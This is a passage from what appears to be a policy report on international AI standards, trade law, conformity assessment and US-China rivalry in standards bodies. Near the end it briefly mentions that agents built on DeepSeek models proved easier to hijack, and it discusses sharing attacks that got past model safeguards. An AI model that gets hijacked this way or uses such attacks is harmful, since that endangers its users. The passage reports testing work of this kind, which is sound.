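However, the complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru managed this, but a country that wanted the EU to base its AI rules on ISO/IEC 42001 would find it much harder. The EU could cite the Commission's finding that the standard doesn't suit the aims of the AI Act. It could also point out that the WTO agreement covers products and how companies make them, while ISO/IEC 42001 mostly covers how an organisation manages itself.

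A product standard with a numerical limit would be harder to dismiss. If ISO and IEC agreed that triage software may overlook 5 per cent of urgent patients, a country that wanted 2 per cent would have to justify the difference, and it would probably succeed. In a later dispute over tuna, a WTO panel rejected Mexico's claim under Article 2.4 because Mexico had not shown that an international standard would meet American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. The agreement thus leaves governments considerable freedom to be stricter than a standard if they can explain why.

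### Which bodies write international standards

The tuna dispute also produced the leading ruling on what makes a standard international. The United States restricted use of the label "dolphin-safe", and Mexico argued that it should have used the definition in a regional dolphin conservation agreement to which both countries belonged. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), the WTO Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members.

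The body must be open without discrimination at every stage of its work. The dolphin agreement failed this test because a new country could join only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it. The Appellate Body was less strict about experience, and said that even a body that had written only one standard could qualify. It left open whether the procedure must meet other conditions, such as consensus.

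ISO and IEC should pass this test easily. Taiwan is a WTO member with no seat in ISO, but a panel would be unlikely to exclude either body on that ground, since the WTO agreement takes many of its definitions from an ISO/IEC guide.

IEEE's status is less certain. Anyone can join, which helps its case, and the United States has long argued that how a body works matters more than whether its members are countries. But the Appellate Body also said that the process must not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. A government that disliked an IEEE standard could object that a large share of the people who wrote it were American.

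The ruling complicates Fort's proposal that like-minded governments jointly set safety thresholds for frontier models. If outsiders can join such a group only by invitation, its thresholds will not count as international standards under the agreement. Other countries would have no duty to use them unless an open body such as SC 42 adopted them.

### How far countries must accept foreign assessments

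The WTO agreement requires less of governments for foreign certificates. Under Article 6, they must accept the results of other members' assessments "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing government judges equivalence itself, may ask for consultations first, and may limit acceptance to assessors that the exporting country has designated.

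Article 6 also directs governments to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* overstates this by claiming in its full title that the agreement "recognises" the laboratory accreditors' own arrangement, which now belongs to Global ACI. Article 6 gives accreditation as an example of useful evidence, and a government can consider it and still insist on its own test.

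Other provisions are more useful to an exporter. Assessments may not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence, and foreign products must not wait longer than domestic ones. When a product changes, the authorities may check only as much as they need to confirm that it still complies. This would help AI developers, who change their products often, although an authority could reasonably say that a small update to a model might affect all its answers.

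Developers cannot bring a WTO case themselves. They have to persuade their government to do it, and a government may prefer not to challenge a rule it would like to copy.

### National security and online services

Under the agreement, national security is a legitimate objective for a regulation, although the regulation must still not restrict trade more than necessary. It is also an accepted reason for departing from international guidance on assessment. Under Article 10.8.3, no member has to provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government could therefore require a security test for AI and refuse to reveal what it covers, which would make it hard for another country to show that the test was too strict.

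The WTO's general agreement on trade in goods has a broader exception for essential security interests, which applies in cases including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States has argued that each country alone decides when it may rely on this exception. WTO panels rejected that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, and again in 2022, over American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Whether the exception also covers the agreement on technical barriers is disputed.

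In practice, a government that loses before a WTO panel can often escape the consequences by appealing. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, so the case stays unresolved. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeal arrangement, but the United States has not.

A bigger gap for AI is that the agreement on technical barriers excludes services. Triage software built into a hospital monitor is clearly part of a product. If the hospital instead sends patients' details to the developer's servers and gets back a ranking, the developer seems to be selling a service, even though the software may be identical. WTO members have argued since the 1990s about how to classify what companies deliver electronically, without settling the question.

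Services come under a separate agreement with weaker rules. Dispute panels take international standards into account, but countries have no duty to base their regulations on them, as they do for goods. Countries can choose whether to recognise foreign certificates, although a country that recognises one partner's must give others a chance to negotiate. Many of the agreement's obligations also apply only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. The models that worry people most are frontier models, which customers mostly use as a service over the internet, so trade law gives ISO and IEC standards the least support for them.

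### Electrical products and IT security

Countries have accepted one another's certificates for decades where they saw a benefit. The CB scheme, the IEC's certification scheme for electrical products, had 54 member countries in 2025, according to the IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). IECEE's *Member bodies* lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel as voting members and Iran as an observer. China had seven certifiers in the scheme and the United States had five.

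IECEE's *About the CB Scheme*, an older guide, explains how it works.

1. A kettle manufacturer applies to any certifier that the scheme allows to issue certificates for kettles.
2. A laboratory tests the kettle against the IEC standard. If the manufacturer asks, it also tests for the declared national differences of the countries where the kettle will be on sale, for example because their wiring is different.
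3. The certifier issues a certificate and a detailed report in a common format.
4. The manufacturer takes both to a certifier in each target country, which may ask for a sample to check that it is the same kettle.
5. That certifier normally grants its own national mark without further testing.

Each country therefore keeps its own mark and can keep its own requirements if it declares them, but it gives up repeating the tests. Certifiers that issue certificates must also accept those of the other members. China's CQC, for example, converts foreign CB certificates into CQC certificates and CQC certificates into CB certificates, according to its *IECEE-CB Certification*. IECEE's *Taking Conformity Assessment Further* (2019) says that members trust one another's certificates because they assess the competence of one another's laboratories and certifiers.

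Membership in IECEE does not guarantee that a country will accept foreign test reports. Slides by the Japan National Committee of IECEE from more than a decade ago report that China refused those on electromagnetic interference because of its domestic law. The scheme's managers could only agree to keep negotiating with the Chinese authorities.

The Common Criteria arrangement for IT security is more cautious. Laboratories use ISO/IEC 15408 to evaluate products such as firewalls and smart cards. The standard has seven assurance levels, each requiring a deeper examination than the last. At level 2, evaluators rely mainly on design documents and tests. From level 4, they also examine the source code or its equivalent.

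About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, including the United States, India, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. Roughly half of them issue certificates, and the others only accept them. China and Russia have both adopted ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard but are not members, so a shared standard has evidently not been enough for them and the members to accept each other's certificates.

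Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, unless the product follows detailed requirements that members have agreed for its type. A government may also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. Some European governments accept one another's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards, so higher-level recognition seems possible within a smaller group whose members trust one another more.

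| | CB scheme | Common Criteria arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Mainly the safety of electrical products | The security of IT products |
| Members | 54 countries, including the United States, China and Russia | About 30 countries, without China or Russia |
| What members accept | Test results and certificates for the IEC standards in the scheme | Certificates for agreed types of product, and otherwise only the lower levels |
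| What each state keeps | Its own mark and its declared national differences | Decisions about classified and national security use |

The difference depends a lot on what the assessors are looking for. A kettle's leakage current is easy to measure again, and no government gains much from hiding a fault in another country's kettles. A security evaluator looks for weaknesses that an attacker could use, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill. Some governments also employ attackers, and if a foreign laboratory reports a weakness to its own intelligence service instead of the manufacturer, the certificate will look the same as one based on an honest evaluation.

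An AI system can raise both kinds of question. The error rate of triage software is fairly easy to measure again, but a security evaluator has to judge whether someone has tampered with its training data.

### One triage system in three markets

Suppose a company in Singapore makes software that reads vital signs and nurses' notes and ranks patients waiting in an emergency department by urgency. The company wants to sell it in the EU, the United States and China, which all treat it as a medical device. An accredited laboratory has tested the software on 10,000 past cases. Of the 500 patients who needed immediate treatment, it ranked 25 too low, a miss rate of 5 per cent. A product certifier has issued a certificate that names the version and reports the result.

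The company could not sell the software in any of the three markets on the basis of this certificate. In the EU, such a device would normally need approval from a notified body, and the AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do that work only if their country has an agreement with the EU. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes its own decision. China's National Medical Products Administration requires the company to register the device and appoint a representative in China.

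Much of the evidence could still be used in all three.

| Evidence | What could cross borders | What each authority would probably check again |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages quality and AI risks | The audit report | Duties specific to its own law |
| Identity of the software | The version, intended use and known limits | Whether the version on sale is the same one |
| Miss rate | The test method, the data description and the result | Whether the result holds for local patients, and whether it is low enough |
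| Cybersecurity | Results of routine tests | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, especially in large hospitals |
| Use of patient data | A description of where the data came from | Whether the company obtained, stores and transfers data lawfully |

Regulators already share some of the evidence in the first row. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme in which a single audit of a device maker's quality system can serve all five regulators. The EU is only an observer, and China does not take part. Since February 2026, the FDA has based its quality rules on ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers, but certification to that standard does not exempt a company from FDA inspections.

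If the European authorities accept a miss rate of up to 6 per cent and the FDA accepts up to 4, the software passes in Europe and fails in the United States on the same result, even though neither authority has reason to doubt the laboratory. But the test included only 500 urgent patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 7.3 per cent. Both authorities might reasonably ask for a larger sample, and the company could run one test for both.

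The Chinese authority has a good reason to ask for local data. Suppose Chinese hospitals try the software on their own records and it misses 20 of 200 urgent patients, or 10 per cent. If the software worked equally well in both places, a difference this large would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. The cause could be a poor translation of the nurses' notes or a different mix of illnesses. An authority that relied on the original certificate would have let the company sell software that misses urgent patients at twice the promised rate.

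A request for a test on local patients is therefore easy to defend under the WTO agreement. The authority would find it harder to justify making the company repeat the original test, on the same 10,000 cases, in a domestic laboratory. Unless the authority has reason to distrust the first laboratory, the repetition mainly delays the company and gives its local competitors an advantage.

Sending the data abroad may be difficult too. Chinese law restricts exports of health data. A 2025 American rule restricts transfers to China of health data on more than 10,000 Americans, though it exempts some data that regulators need to approve a device. The company could avoid much of this by sending its software to a laboratory in each country, which would run the same test on local records and share only the error counts. This requires an agreed test method, which SC 42 can supply, and trust in the laboratories,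 which accreditors can help to provide.

Updates would make the certificate less useful over time. If the company improves the software and the three authorities approve the change at different times, hospitals in different markets could be using different versions. The FDA and the EU both let a developer describe certain future changes in advance, so that each one doesn't need a full new assessment. A common format for those descriptions would be useful, and the authorities could adopt one without agreeing on how many missed patients are acceptable.

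Public hospitals could still refuse to buy the software if it lacks a domestic certificate. The WTO agreement on technical barriers does not cover the specifications that government bodies set for their own purchases. A separate agreement on public procurement does, but China is not a party to it.

### The case for partial recognition

The triage example suggests that countries could share test methods and results while each decides what to do with them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Position*. They want laws to define acceptable behaviour and technical standards to specify how developers demonstrate it. Each AI system would carry a machine-readable label with measurements of its bias and energy use and a record of where its data came from. Regulators could read the same label and apply different limits.

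Such a label might spread without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues compare it to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became common after the American government began to require it from suppliers. Large hospital groups could likewise require the label for triage software, and a developer that had produced it for one customer could give it to others at little extra cost.

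One weakness of the proposal is that developers could pick the most flattering measures of fairness, as long as they reported at least one overall and one for subgroups. A hospital can't compare two triage systems if one label shows overall accuracy and the other shows missed emergencies. Regulators would need to agree on which errors developers must report for each type of system, though this is still much easier than agreeing on a limit.

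Partial recognition would be most useful for hiring models, triage software and other narrow products. It would save developers from paying for the same test several times and let smaller countries rely on laboratories that they couldn't afford to build. But governments would probably exclude military systems and the most capable frontier models, for the same reasons that they limit recognition of IT security certificates, so even a well-organised system could end up covering only the less dangerous kinds of AI.

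The Common Criteria arrangement is a closer precedent for frontier models than the CB scheme, whose laboratories test electrical products. After more than a decade of experience, the arrangement's members lowered the level up to which they generally recognise certificates. Supporters might still argue that trust can grow, since the CB scheme has expanded from about 276 laboratories when IECEE wrote its older guide to 605 in 2025.

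*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites a statement by the British AI institute that evaluations cannot yet serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. If the institute would not certify a model based on its own tests, it can hardly expect a foreign government to accept the results as a certificate.

Governments could share reports of failed tests more easily than certificates. A country that relies on a foreign certificate has to trust the tester's skill and honesty, but to check a reported failure it may only need to repeat the attack that got past the model's safeguards. Rivals could conceivably exchange such reports even if they never accepted each other's certificates. They would have to be careful how they did so, because criminals and intelligence services could also use a working attack.

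The right to refuse a foreign certificate is also less valuable for the most dangerous systems. A country that distrusts a certificate for triage software can protect its patients by keeping the software out of its hospitals. But Scholefield and colleagues point out that national borders cannot contain the harms people fear from the most advanced models. If someone abroad used such a model to develop a biological weapon, a country that had banned the model would still be exposed to the weapon.

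## Rivalry between the United States and China in standards bodies

The American and Chinese governments both officially support international standards, and each wants more influence over them. The White House accuses China of using international bodies for its own ends. An AI certificate that worked in both countries would need a standard that experts from both could accept and assessors that both governments trusted.

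### What the two governments want

In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan for standards of every kind. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as the *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021). The plan called for the market to have as large a role as the government in producing standards by 2025. It also aimed to raise China's "conversion rate", roughly the share of suitable international standards that China has adopted as national ones, above 85 per cent. According to the US International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development*, the plan included subsidies for standards work, particularly on emerging technologies.

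In 2024, China's industry ministry set a target of at least 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, and of taking part in at least 20 international ones. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, counted 344 AI standards in China's plans by December 2025. Most of China's effort is therefore going into standards for its own market.

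China set out its international AI policy in July 2025 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. The plan supports the role of ISO, IEC and the ITU, and more dialogue between national standards bodies. One of its proposals for helping developing countries is "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", but the ministry didn't explain who would do the assessments or what they would examine. The ministry also promised to respect national sovereignty, so each country would presumably decide for itself whether to take part.

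The American government has traditionally left standards to companies. In its *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), the Biden administration kept that approach but promised more money for research and more effort to get Americans and their allies into leading positions. It accused unnamed "strategic competitors" of using standards to advance "military-industrial policies and autocratic objectives". It also admitted that American companies sometimes stay away from standards committees to protect their secrets or save money.

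The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released three days before the Chinese plan, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In it, the Trump administration criticizes burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition. The bodies it lists include the ITU but not ISO or IEC. The administration also wants to export American AI to allies as a package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

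Neither government has changed course in 2026, but both have taken new steps. ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy, 2025* (2025), published in January 2026, promises to defend international standards against "geopolitical manipulation". ANSI also wants to draw on "multiple sources of international standards", which leaves room for IEEE alongside ISO and IEC. In February NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents. FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, presents the initiative as a response to China. In March the White House asked Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a new AI rulemaking body, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-Led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). China has drafted new rules on how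 Chinese organisations take part in ISO and IEC, and has founded its own AI organisation.

### How much influence China has

By December 2025 more than 100 Chinese experts had registered with SC 42, according to SESEC. That is about an eighth of the roughly 800 experts the committee had counted a year earlier. China supplied the heads of two of the five main working groups. Chinese experts had led work on six of SC 42's published documents and were leading work on five more. One of the six is TS 4213, the classifier measurement method that an assessor could use on the hiring model. China is one of the committee's most active members, but the chair and secretariat are American.

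Across all fields, China proposed 880 international standards between 2021 and 2025 and led the writing of 532, according to official figures reported by Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. ISO alone publishes more than a thousand standards a year, so China led at most about a tenth of the total, less than its share of the world economy. But these counts give a standard for bamboo flooring the same weight as one for testing AI, so they are a poor measure of influence in important fields such as AI.

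Those who think China is trying to steer the rules can cite Chinese experts who recommend it. Wang (2026), of China's national standards institute, writes in *The R&D Support System for Artificial Intelligence in the United States* that China should set up global institutions under its own leadership and "compete for international discourse power". Chinese companies can also come under pressure to vote together. In 2018 Lenovo was heavily criticised at home for having earlier supported a 5G coding method that American companies favoured over one from Huawei. Its founder had to publicly defend the company's patriotism.

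Gong and Zhang instead attribute China's growing influence to its research, market reforms and cooperation with other countries. China is also not the only country that campaigns for posts. *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change* describes American worries about Chinese candidates winning chairmanships and quotes a State Department plan for a concerted American effort in international bodies.

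The numbers fit both explanations, because a country would send many engineers if it had large technology companies or if it planned to dominate. The voting rules matter more than the numbers. In SC 42, China has one vote however many experts it sends, so it needs support from dozens of other countries. The 5G dispute took place in a body where each company votes. IEEE's entity projects work similarly, so a government that could direct its companies' votes would gain more at IEEE than at ISO and IEC.

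### China's wireless security standard

In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. The encryption was secret, and only about two dozen Chinese companies had access to it. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, often a competitor, and probably show it their designs. American chipmakers objected, three members of the US cabinet wrote to the Chinese government, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

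China then proposed WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. IEEE's own security standard for Wi-Fi, which was already in wide use, went to a vote at the same time. Opponents argued that a second standard was unnecessary and that they could not properly evaluate WAPI's cipher because it was secret. China published the cipher in January 2006, shortly before voting ended, but the national bodies approved IEEE's standard and rejected WAPI. China accused IEEE's supporters of unfair tactics and appealed without success. It proposed WAPI again in 2009 and withdrew the project two years later.

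Losing the vote at ISO and IEC deprived China of the foreign market for WAPI, but China could still set the rules at home. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it.

China is drafting nine national documents on AI agents, seven of them about how agents identify, find and communicate with one another. Chinese experts told SESEC that the documents might later become national standards, some of them compulsory. American companies already use other protocols, such as one Anthropic introduced in 2024. If China made its own protocols compulsory, an agent that had passed a security test with an American protocol would need another test for the Chinese market.

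### The NSA's ciphers

In 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, published two ciphers called Simon and Speck for devices with little computing power. The American delegation later asked the ISO/IEC committee on information security to include them in an international standard.

Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting the NSA's effort to make its Simon and Speck ciphers part of an ISO/IEC standard. They remembered a random number generator that the agency had promoted and that had become part of an earlier ISO/IEC standard. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Nobody had found a hidden weakness in Simon or Speck, but critics thought the NSA had explained too little about how it designed them. The agency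 offered to drop the weaker versions, but in April 2018 the committee voted to stop the work.

Distrust of the NSA evidently varied between committees. Later the same year, a different ISO/IEC committee, which deals with identification tags, published both ciphers for use in radio tags.

The dispute suggests that openness alone may not make foreign governments trust an AI assessment. The ciphers met suspicion even though they were short and public, and any cryptographer could look for faults. An outsider can learn far less about a frontier model from an evaluator's report, especially if the developer has redacted it. An evaluation by CAISI might meet the same suspicion abroad if intelligence agencies had helped with it.

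### Facial recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Besides covering file formats, the drafts suggested uses such as police monitoring of public places and checking employees' attendance at work.

Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy in the form of a technical standard. The campaign group Article 19 complained that hardly any experts on human rights or data protection attended the meetings. Few American or European companies were there to object, since they write most of their standards elsewhere. The ITU can approve a draft without a formal vote if it raises no regulatory questions and nobody objects within four weeks. The ITU approved some of the surveillance standards and continued to work on others.

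ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because they can't afford to write their own. This gave the Chinese companies, like any supplier, a commercial reason to take part, since their products would already match the standard when a city asked for bids. The problem was that the people likely to be surveilled had almost no say in the standards.

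The White House still complains about these standards. It wants to advocate American values more vigorously, but that would require American experts to attend the meetings. The American companies that walked out of the ITU have made it easier for Chinese companies to get standards approved there, and the standards are probably worse as a result.

### Huawei and the reviewers

The dispute over Huawei began with US export law rather than a standards proposal. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. Anyone supplying a listed company with technology covered by US export rules needs a licence.

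IEEE is an American corporation, so it has to obey U.S. export controls. It told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, since unpublished papers might contain controlled technology. Huawei employees could still attend standards meetings and vote. In protest, a professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended contact with part of IEEE. After a few days the Commerce Department clarified the rules, and IEEE lifted the restriction in early June.

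The episode was short, but it showed Chinese engineers that the American government could limit what they did in a supposedly international association. The distinction IEEE drew also matters for AI. Its lawyers worried about material Huawei's staff would see before publication, while open standards meetings seemed safe to them.

### Export controls on standards work

American companies were less sure that standards meetings were legally safe. An engineer who explains an unpublished design to a Huawei engineer on the same committee may be exporting technology under American law, even if both are in the same room. Some companies told their staff to say less or stay away, which left Huawei freer to influence the standards.

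The Commerce Department responded in June 2020 with an exemption that covered only Huawei and only less sensitive technology. In September 2022 the department extended it to other companies on the Entity List, and to software and some encryption. The White House cited this change in 2023 as an example of removing barriers to American participation. The department revised its definition of standards-related activity again in July 2024.

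The exemption does not cover the most tightly controlled technology, and participants must intend to publish the standard they are working on. Work on a draft vocabulary or a test method fits that condition. A Chinese assessor who wanted to examine an unreleased American model would not be helping to write a published standard, so the exemption probably would not apply.

Financial sanctions can be stricter, because they may forbid Americans from providing any service to a listed person or organisation. ISO and IEC are based in Switzerland, but American law still affects their AI work because ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and many of the committee's experts work for American companies.

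### Russia after 2022

How standards bodies treated Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 suggests what would happen to standards work in a much worse conflict. CEN and CENELEC suspended their cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian standards bodies within weeks. ISO and IEC kept Russia as a member, and Russia still has a vote in the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment.

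ISO and IEC had a practical reason to be more cautious than CEN and CENELEC. Russia belongs to the WTO, so expelling it from ISO and IEC might have cast doubt on their openness and given other governments an excuse to ignore their standards. CEN and CENELEC risked less because they are regional organisations.

Sanctions against Russia disrupted certification more than membership in standards bodies. In December 2022 the EU banned European companies from providing product testing and technical inspection services to the Russian government and Russian companies. A Russian manufacturer therefore could not hire a European laboratory to test a product against an ISO standard, even though Russian engineers could still comment on ISO drafts.

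### The dispute over distillation

American and Chinese officials are now arguing over distillation, an issue much closer to frontier AI. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

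In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself. The American complaint is about scale and permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

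The dispute over distillation makes independent testing harder. A safety laboratory, like a company distilling a model, sends the model huge numbers of systematic questions and records the answers. A developer that blocks suspicious customers may therefore block the laboratory too, unless the laboratory identifies itself and so can no longer test without warning. The developer would be even less willing to let a Chinese assessor read its model's chains of thought, which are particularly useful for training a competitor.

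Chinese companies have kept working on AI standards despite the dispute. Staff at Alibaba Cloud, which is part of one of the accused companies, contribute to SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI. That work was continuing in late November, more than two months after the accusation.

### China's new AI organisation

China also wants an organisation where it has more influence than it does in SC 42. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The member list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. The member countries still have about two-fifths of the world's population.

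Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 China ratified the agreement establishing WAICO. China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO did not yet legally exist at that point.

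Under the agreement, WAICO is to deal only with civilian AI, and one of its functions is to align its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Magliveras, 2026). So far, it has no role in certifying or inspecting AI systems.

WAICO's council will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would then be enough if nobody abstained. Magliveras warns that if only three countries ratify, a single vote could carry a decision, although everyone else present would have to abstain. The greater danger at that stage is that a very small group would settle WAICO's procedures before most of its members had joined.

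WAICO could become a rival to SC 42 if its members adopted Chinese AI standards together. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be pluralist or will lead to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Many members have little AI expertise, and China will offer them training and technology as well as standards. However, WAICO's standards might have less weight in trade law than those of ISO and IEC. Any state may apply to join, but the council has to approve the application. If the council turned countries away, a WTO panel could find that WAICO was not open enough to write international standards.

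China's official position is that WAICO should complement existing institutions, and so far there is no sign that Chinese experts are leaving SC 42. They would lose a good deal by leaving, since SC 42's members include most of the countries that buy Chinese technology.

### How far China uses SC 42's standards

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard in 2024, so Chinese and American companies can follow the same requirements for managing AI. China adopted 1,510 international standards across all fields in 2025, and its conversion rate for such standards reached 88.9 per cent, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026). These are the government's own figures, but they suggest that China is not abandoning the international standards system.

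China is more selective about standards that deal with risk and testing. In October 2025 it published a national standard for assessing how well companies manage AI risks. According to SESEC, the standard draws on guidance from ISO/IEC 23894 but has its own grades and method for calculating them.

Generative AI is a more telling case because China leads the international work on it. Experts from Alibaba Cloud are helping write both SC 42's guidance and a Chinese national standard on the same risks. They used the international framework for the national draft, but one of them said its detailed specifications were unlikely to suit China. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard first. If even the leaders of the international project don't plan to adopt its details, a certificate based on it will probably need substantial extra checking in China.

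In December 2025 China also published three national standards for large AI models, including one on how to test and evaluate them. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped write the first two. Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the Chinese counterpart of SC 42, described a move towards a "closed-loop" system in which China develops its own chips, models and evaluation methods. Chinese developers used to rely on foreign testing methods, and they have good reason to want tests that work in Chinese. But a foreign regulator would find the results of those tests harder to interpret.

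### Which parts of certification suffer most

Rivalry between the United States and China is likely to do the least damage to terminology and the most to the inspection of frontier models. The table ranks the areas in between.

| Part of certification | What the two countries have to share | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Definitions they intend to publish | Slight |
| Management standards | Published requirements for organisations | Slight, since China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 |
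| Test methods | Published methods and practical experience | Moderate, since China is writing its own for large models |
| Limits and thresholds | A view of how much harm is acceptable | Considerable, though allies disagree about this too |
| Acceptance of certificates | Trust in each other's assessors | Small for ordinary products, severe where security is at stake |
| Inspection of frontier models | Unpublished technology and knowledge of its weaknesses | The most severe |

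Fort similarly thinks the United States and China could best work together on standards that build trust and set a minimum level of safety, such as incident response plans, while safety thresholds suit a group of like-minded countries.

The Huawei and Russian cases support the order. IEEE restricted access to unpublished papers but not to open meetings, and the American exemption applies to standards meant for publication. The EU banned testing and inspection for Russian customers, but Russia kept its seat in ISO and IEC.

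WAPI and the NSA's ciphers fit less well, because both disputes were over the content of a standard, long before anybody inspected a product. Both disputes concerned security, and in each case other countries feared that the country that had designed the protection knew something they didn't. A standard for protecting AI models from theft or tampering could therefore run into trouble during drafting, even though it would rank near the top of the table as a published document. Simon and Speck also failed mainly because of America's allies, so better relations with China would not remove this kind of distrust.

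Rivalry did not block the ITU's facial recognition standards, but they might have been better if more of China's rivals had taken part. Because an agreed standard can still be a poor one, counting the documents that both countries support would overstate how well cooperation is working.

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so assessors can download and run them without the developer's permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and found that agents built on them were much easier to hijack than agents built on leading American models. DeepSeek could not withdraw CAISI's access, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's. Chinese institutes can't download the leading American models, because the developers keep the weights secret. They can buy access from developers that sell it to them, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China. Even with open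 weights, an assessor can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's internal agents have done, and Chinese developers may stop releasing weights if their models become more dangerous or more valuable.

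## Proposals for an international AI certification body

ISO, IEC and IEEE write AI standards, but no organisation has the job of certifying AI safety worldwide. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap, but they disagree about how much of the work the existing standards bodies could do and whether to certify AI systems, companies or whole countries.

### How much to leave to the standards bodies

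Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) builds most directly on existing standards bodies. Cihon argued that ISO, IEC and IEEE knew how to get experts to agree and spread the resulting standards worldwide, and that governments and markets could enforce them. However, the leading AI laboratories had mostly stayed away from the standards committees. Cihon also worried that the standards being developed might do little for "a culture of responsible deployment" (quoted in Fort). ISO/IEC 42001 has since covered part of that, but no ISO, IEC or IEEE standard yet limits dangerous capabilities.

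Wasi and colleagues, who want AI systems to carry a machine-readable label, would also rely on existing bodies. A group of bodies such as ISO, IEC and IEEE would publish a new version of the label's format every few years, and specialists could add modules for their own fields in between. The developer would digitally sign each label, which would show whether anyone had changed the figures afterwards. Independent auditors could repeat the evaluation on the same data to expose invented figures, but they would need other data to check whether the developer had picked flattering data.

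Wasi and colleagues answer two common objections. The first is that standards can't keep up with AI. They reply that modules can change faster than the core format. The second is that the paperwork would favour large companies. They reply that small companies already suffer most from having to satisfy several incompatible sets of rules. This answers the objection only if regulators accept the label in place of their own forms. If regulators ask for both, small companies will be worse off.

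*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats setting standards, helping countries apply them and monitoring compliance as separate functions. It names ISO and IEC as existing bodies that set standards, but reports little international work on oversight or certification. It outlines an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set standards for the most capable models, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Alternatively, ISO and IEC could keep writing standards while a body with more authority monitored compliance. Splitting the work would avoid the conflict of interest that IEEE has because it both writes standards and certifies against them.

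Other researchers would give a new organisation more power. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an intergovernmental body that would start as a forum for discussion and take on regulation as its support grew. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) calls for an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty, and suspect that experts may have to write some of its standards outside the established bodies to save time.

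| Proposal | Role of the existing standards bodies | Role of new arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Cihon | Write the standards | None |
| Wasi and colleagues | Maintain a common format for reporting risks | Independent auditors check the reports |
| Ho and colleagues | Could keep writing standards | An organisation sets standards for the most capable models and may monitor compliance |
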